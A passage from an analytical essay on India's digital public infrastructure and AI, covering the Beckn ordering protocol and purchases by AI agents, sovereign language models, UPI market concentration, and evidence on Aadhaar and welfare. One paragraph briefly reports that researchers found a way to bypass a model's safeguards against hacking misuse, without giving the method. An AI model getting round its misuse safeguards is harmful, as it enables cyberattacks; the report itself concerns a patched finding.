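CDPI (2026) announced on 21 August that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and the National e-Governance Division, part of the IT ministry. They agreed to develop AI and DPI together, building on DigiLocker, Entity Locker (a similar service for organisations) and API Setu, a government platform for publishing APIs. The aims include easier access to credit and affordable use of AI. The announcement contains no budget, targets or timetable, so it shows official interest in the approach but not yet any results.

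### Beckn and a purchase by an AI agent

Varma's role is clearest in Beckn, the ordering protocol. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pramod Varma* profile calls him Beckn's "genesis author". Nair told Schneider that the work began in November 2018, when he met Nilekani to discuss a protocol for transport. While writing it, the team realised that booking a ride involves much the same steps as buying almost anything else, so they made the protocol general.

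*Open Networks* (Shrivastava and Damle, 2023) divides a Beckn transaction into discovery, when a buyer looks through sellers' catalogues; order, when the two sides agree on terms; and fulfilment, which covers delivery. On a platform such as Amazon, one company controls all three stages. Beckn lets the buyer use one app and the seller another, much as two people can exchange emails through different providers. ONDC, India's open commerce network, runs on Beckn.

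Suppose Asha asks an AI agent to buy a pressure cooker that works on her induction stove, for no more than 2,000 rupees. Beckn's specification for version 2 does not describe a purchase by an agent, but its ordinary steps would apply:

1. Sellers' apps have already uploaded their catalogues to a shared discovery service.
2. Asha's agent works through a buyer app, which sends a "discover" request containing her requirements. The service returns the cookers that match.
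3. The agent chooses one. The buyer app now contacts the seller's app directly with a "select" message, and the seller replies with a price.
4. An "init" message settles the delivery address and payment terms.
5. Asha approves the payment with her UPI PIN, and a "confirm" message places the order. Beckn works alongside separate payment systems, so a network could use something other than UPI.
6. The seller ships the cooker. Further messages let the agent track the delivery, cancel the order or ask for support.

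Version 2 is a release candidate, meant for experiments and pilots while working networks stay on version 1. In version 1, a gateway passes each search to the sellers' apps, which reply separately.

The protocol settles how the apps communicate, but leaves a good deal to the people who run each network:

| Question | What Beckn provides | What others must settle |
|---|---|---|
| What is for sale, and at what price? | A common format for catalogues and orders | Whether sellers describe their goods truthfully |
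| Who sent the order? | Signed messages and a public registry of apps | Whether Asha authorised what her agent did |
| Which offers come first? | A discovery service that can rank and filter | The ranking rules |
| What happens if the purchase goes wrong? | Messages for cancellation and support | Fees, refunds, disputes and liability |

Asha's PIN proves that she approved the payment, but she may want the agent to reorder groceries every week without asking her. The seller then needs evidence that the agent is acting within her instructions. Speakers at an Indian finance conference in October 2026 said that adoption of such payments depended on verifying agents' identities and permissions, according to Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026). AP2, a separate protocol for payments by AI agents, addresses the same problem. Existing payment systems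 are designed for instructions from a person and have no secure way to check an agent's authority.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two linked records, called mandates. One secures the details of what the agent is buying, the other covers the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. AP2 is designed to work inside a shopping protocol, so a network could in principle combine it with Beckn.

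Better records would still not settle who pays for a mistake. Suppose the cooker arrives and doesn't work on an induction stove. If the seller's catalogue wrongly listed it as compatible, Asha has an ordinary complaint against the seller. If the catalogue was right and the agent misread it, the seller delivered what the agent ordered. A record of Asha's instructions would help to show where the error occurred, but a contract, the network's rules or the law would have to determine whether she or the agent's developer bears the cost.

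Agents also change who chooses. Nair recalled that taxi and auto-rickshaw drivers in Bangalore came to him because they disliked how Uber's algorithm assigned rides. They wanted an app that showed riders all the available drivers and let the riders pick. With a shopping agent, software again chooses for the buyer. The agent may serve the buyer better than a platform's algorithm would if nobody pays its maker to favour certain sellers and the discovery service ranks sellers fairly.

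Varma's colleagues have made the case for agents on open networks more fully than he has. In 2025 Beckn Labs and Google Cloud released Beckn Onix, software that connects an organisation's existing systems to a Beckn network and lets developers add AI agents. In ChannelDrive's *Beckn Labs, Google Partner to Drive Adoption of Open Networks* (2025), Varma said that open networks would enable "seamless, trusted, cross-sectoral digital interactions", but the claims about agents in that announcement came from Google and Nair. Nilekani went further at the India AI summit in February 2026. Asianet Newsable's *AI agents on open networks key to societal change* (2026) reports that he described "inclusion at a massive scale", giving the example of a farmer or small electricity producer making deals through an agent in their own language.

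Nair told Schneider that an economy of AI agents needs neutral infrastructure that produces trust, and compared it to the brakes that let cars go faster. Beckn's signatures and registry provide part of that trust, because they show which app a promise came from. A buyer also needs to know that she can get her money back, which depends on each network's dispute rules.

Beckn has competitors for this role. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* says that no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web, and describes the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed with several large retailers. Nair worries that big technology companies could use protocols to get their own way. An agent that supports only Google and Shopify's protocol might be unable to find a small Indian shop listed only on a Beckn network, unless someone connects the two protocols.

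## Opposing views and the evidence on where they part

An Indian shop loses some customers if foreign shopping agents cannot find it, but Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the start-up Sarvam AI, fears the broader risk that India could come to depend on other countries for AI as a whole. Researchers at IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, doubt that India's digital public infrastructure is as public as its name suggests, and they think private companies take most of the gains.

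### The case for building models at home

Raghavan, who helped build Aadhaar, spoke at the India AI Impact Summit on the same day as Varma. Varma played down a national language model, while Raghavan said India had to build one. In his talk, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he recalled that much of the technology behind digital identity was proprietary before Aadhaar, and that India gained control by creating its own. He considers a lead in model size or chip speed temporary, but he warned that a country that cannot build AI from the foundations will become a "digital colony".

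The danger of being cut off is only part of his case. India has 22 official languages, and Raghavan said that the way people speak changes every 50 kilometres. A company in California has little commercial reason to handle all that variation well. Indian users also need very cheap AI, which favours small, efficient models. One of Sarvam's language models, for example, runs on a single chip. He also wants Indians to understand the technology as well as use it. Engineers who have trained a model are better able to test and repair one than engineers who have only rented access.

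Sarvam's results support him up to a point. A team of 15 built its models, the largest of which has 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Raghavan said this model's outputs beat those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemini Flash, and that it outscored the previous year's DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model more than six times its size. But these were mid-sized or older models, not the best available. Sarvam's systems were also handling over a million minutes of conversation a day in 11 Indian languages. Raghavan said that training the language models would have been impossible without a government grant of computing power. Because models become outdated quickly, the state would have to keep funding new ones.

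### The case that India's DPI is not public enough

IT for Change's *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* (2025) accepts that Indian systems are open and interoperable but argues that this is not enough, because a few private firms capture most of the value from infrastructure the state builds and data citizens supply.

One of its examples is the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, which gives patients a health ID and lets hospitals, laboratories and insurers exchange records. A researcher told IT for Change in an interview that people who wanted a Covid vaccine had to use a government portal that automatically created a health ID. IT for Change calls this a "data fee" for medical care, which someone who needs a vaccine or a hospital bed can't easily refuse.

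The other example is Agri Stack, a national farming project that links a farmer's ID to records of land, crop insurance and weather. The agriculture ministry signed more than ten agreements with private entities, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Indian company Jio, with little consultation of farmers. Telangana's separate data exchange has rules on consent, but IT for Change objects that the state treats the pooled data as its own property. IT for Change also warns that a lender could use such data to find people desperate enough to accept bad terms, though it does not document a case. This risk bears on Varma's case for cheap small loans, because the records that make an honest lender's checks cheaper would also help a predatory one.

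Sengupta, Barbosa and Samdub (2025), in *Understanding interrelationships between AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI)*, ask who holds power when governments combine the two. They think public bodies control DPI in name, but private companies often control it in practice. They warn that DPI could produce "alt Big Tech", meaning Indian giants no more accountable to the public than American ones.

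Citizens contribute samples of Indian languages to an open repository through BhashaDaan, a government project. A chatbot called Jugalbandi combined that data with OpenAI's GPT model to answer questions about government schemes, so volunteers were improving a service that still needed an American company. Jugalbandi's makers gave no public updates after its 2023 launch, and its website later went offline.

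A national model alone would not satisfy these critics. Sarvam is a private company that trained its models with public help, so the public could reasonably ask what it gets in return.

### Can a country rely on models made elsewhere?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed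 the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government lifted that order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The dispute was about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases.

This is a very clear example of Raghavan's point, because a foreign government took a product away from Indian users without notice and for a reason unrelated to India. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. An Indian company that had built its service on Fable 5 could have moved to an older model that evening, if its software allowed the change.

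Changing suppliers would be harder if an order covered several companies at once, so a country with five suppliers can still be exposed if all five are subject to the same government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Varma has not answered Raghavan directly in his published talks and interviews. He puts using AI ahead of producing it, but his list of parts for AI includes open-source models. The best reply his principles allow is to keep an open-weight model in reserve, though this is an inference and not his own statement. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download a copy and run it on a server in Pune, where no foreign official can switch it off.

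Open weights protect well against a sudden loss of access but less well against slow dependence, because the developer may stop publishing new versions and the copy in Pune will then fall behind. Running that copy also takes chips, and Sengupta and colleagues point out that the American company Nvidia has the largest share of that market. A national model depends even more on chips, since training a model takes far more of them than running one. The order of June 2026 is therefore a good argument for having a reserve, but a weaker one for training a model from scratch. Raghavan's points about languages and skills are a better argument for that.

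A government could test its reserve by cutting a working service off from its foreign model for a week, switching to a stored open-weight model, and counting how many requests the service still handled correctly in each language. If the results were good in Hindi but poor in Santali, one of the smaller official languages, Raghavan would be right about Santali. The government could then give the same requests to a Sarvam model and to an open-weight model given extra training in Santali, and compare the cost per correct answer.

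### Do open standards spread market power?

UPI lets any qualifying app compete, yet two apps handle most of the payments. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) gives their shares of payments by number:

| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% |

NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of payments. It gave the large apps until the end of 2022 to comply, and has since extended the deadline twice, by two years each time, to 31 December 2026. People aware of the matter told Business Standard that a third extension was likely, though NPCI had not decided.

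At the pace of the past two years, Google Pay would fall below the 30 per cent cap within a year, while PhonePe would take more than eleven years. Enforcing the cap might not speed this up much, because an app over the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but its existing users could keep paying through it as often as they liked.

NPCI's hesitation has to do with fees. Smaller apps were hoping to use income from a charge on merchants to attract customers. The government announced such a charge in September, but it had not taken effect by the end of November. The charge may help smaller apps less than they hope, because it would apply to each payment and so bring the most money to the apps that handle the most payments.

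PhonePe denies that its size keeps anyone out. Sameer Nigam, its chief executive, says UPI has 450 million users, another 600 million people still to reach, and no barrier to entry. Rahul Chari, its chief technology officer, says users can easily replace one UPI app with another. Varma's principles support a similar reply. Open standards let Asha leave PhonePe without changing her bank or asking Ravi to change his app, though they don't guarantee equal market shares. Customers of a closed payment system don't have that protection, and the fall of eight percentage points in two years suggests that some people use it. Even so, after ten years of open standards, two companies still carry more than three-quarters of the traffic, so the standards alone have not spread market power widely.

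The operator of the shared part can also have too much power. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, note that NPCI decides which apps may join UPI while promoting its own app, BHIM. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry found that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. The committee recommended wider ownership and a clear separation between running the infrastructure and regulating it, but its advice was not legally binding and nobody followed it.

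ONDC, a network built on Beckn, has had most success with a simple product, metro and bus tickets. It handles ticketing for more than 500,000 journeys a day, or about 15 million a month, according to Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026). That is around 30 per cent of online public transport transactions, and passengers can buy the tickets in more than 40 apps. A metro ticket has a fixed price, needs no delivery and looks the same in every app. Goods from shops are harder to standardise, and ONDC is still experimenting with them. Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU, bets on local stores* (2026) reported that it planned to begin a trial in parts of Delhi in December, in which neighbourhood shops would deliver mobile phones within four hours. The ticket figures show that people use the network, but not how evenly sales are divided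 among the apps.

AI models are harder to standardise than payments or tickets. NPCI can write down exactly what a 100-rupee payment should do, but nobody can specify a good answer to a farmer's question about a diseased crop as exactly. Even if a new model is easy to connect, the ministry still has to find out whether it gives worse advice than the old one.

Cost is the other difference. A new UPI app can use an existing network, while a company must pay to train a new foundation model before it has any customers for it. Sengupta and colleagues add that more users bring an AI company more data, which may improve its model and attract still more users. Common connections reduce neither the training cost nor this data advantage. Varma's call for shared computing power is aimed at the cost, but it is unclear whether much trade ever took place through Open Cloud Compute.

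Although Varma has not proposed it, a public body could apply his principles by building a shared set of test questions, with answers checked by local experts, for every ministry to use. This small, reusable part would make changing models less risky. The public body would need to keep some questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

Ministries could settle much of this argument by publishing the price of each change of model, the staff time spent on testing, and the errors in the first few months. If changing takes little money and staff time, and ministries do it, suppliers will have to compete even if only a handful of companies can afford to train a model. AI will probably end up at least as concentrated as UPI if ministries have the right to leave but never use it.

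### Do minimal data and consent protect people?

Aadhaar's central database of fingerprints and iris scans conflicts with both the federated principle and CDPI's warning about honeypots. If fingerprints leak, people can't replace them as they would a password.

The designers centralised Aadhaar to stop people enrolling twice. The identity authority compares each newcomer's biometrics with everyone else's, which would be much harder across dozens of separate databases. Varma could reply that Aadhaar centralises only what this comparison needs and leaves bank, tax and health records where they are. This is a fair defence of the original design but a less convincing description of the whole system, because once many databases contain people's Aadhaar numbers, an official or thief who obtains several of those databases can match up the records.

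A short record also does not help people the system fails to recognise. A fingerprint check produces a probability that two prints match, and Sengupta and colleagues cite reports that manual labourers with worn fingerprints lost access to welfare. They add that a mistake in a basic system such as identity can shut a person out of every service that relies on it. Reuse, which Varma treats as the test of good infrastructure, therefore spreads errors as well as benefits.

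The best evidence on this comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial that they reported in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020). Ration shops there sell subsidised grain, and some of it disappears before it reaches the people it is meant for. The state wanted customers to prove their identity with an Aadhaar fingerprint check. The researchers randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts would start first, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries, and compared them with the sub-districts that started later. They found that:

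- The checks did not measurably reduce the loss of grain. A shopkeeper can confirm a customer's identity and still hand over less than the full ration.
- Collecting rations cost beneficiaries about 17 per cent more on average, counting their time and wasted trips.
- The 23 per cent of beneficiaries who had not linked Aadhaar to their ration card beforehand received about 10 per cent less by value.

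The state then began using the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut new deliveries to match. Losses fell sharply, but between about a fifth and a third of the reduction in government spending came from beneficiaries receiving less. The state made this second change in all the sub-districts at once, so the evidence for its effects is a before-and-after comparison, which is weaker than the randomised part.

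The trial also casts doubt on the large savings that officials credit to Aadhaar. In 2021 the head of the identity authority said that removing fake beneficiaries had saved 2.25 trillion rupees, about $30 billion. IT for Change objects that nobody can independently verify the figure. The Jharkhand results show that recorded spending can fall partly because genuine beneficiaries went without food.

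Varma could reply that Aadhaar confirms identity, while the state sets the rules on rations. He also designed for failure, with paper documents and operators who help people through a check. Both points are true, but they leave the state government and the shopkeeper with the heavy burden of offering another way to collect the grain when the fingerprint reader fails. The same would apply to an AI system that helped decide who receives a subsidy.

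The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Varma credits with giving people control of their data, has important gaps for AI. IT for Change points out that neither the Act nor the national health data policy has safeguards for the reuse of anonymised data. If a hospital gave an AI company a million scans with the names removed, the patients might have no say and no share of the profits. The Act also exempts some research and statistical work, as long as nobody uses it to make decisions about a particular person, and it is debatable whether this exemption covers training commercial models.

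A more basic gap, according to Rajkotwala and Jadhav, is that no Indian statute defines DPI. A system can serve a hundred million people without taking on extra legal duties. The Act requires yearly impact assessments and audits only from organisations the government designates. Aadhaar has its own law, but the Right to Information Act does not cover the companies that run UPI and ONDC.

Digi Yatra uses facial recognition to check in airline passengers. The government said that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the app was also sending data to Amazon servers linked to the private company that built it. No law had required an independent check of the app before millions of people used it. The head of Digi Yatra has since said that he wants "DPI status" for the system so that it can expand into hotels, offices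 and examinations, but nobody has explained who could grant that status.

IT for Change proposes a remedy that fits Varma's principles well. Each citizen would receive a "citizen data statement", similar to a bank statement, listing every use of their personal data. A farmer could then see that a lender had looked at her land record and complain if she had never agreed to it, but she would also need somebody with the power to act on the complaint.

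More trials like the one in Jharkhand would show whether AI makes these problems better or worse. A state could first introduce an AI system for subsidy applications in randomly chosen districts, then visit a sample of applicants at home. Counting wrongful refusals as carefully as wrongful payments would show whether any savings came from stopping fraud or from refusing people who should have been paid. To check consent, an independent auditor could randomly sample the times an AI developer obtained DPI data and ask the people concerned whether they had agreed and whether they could have refused without losing a service.
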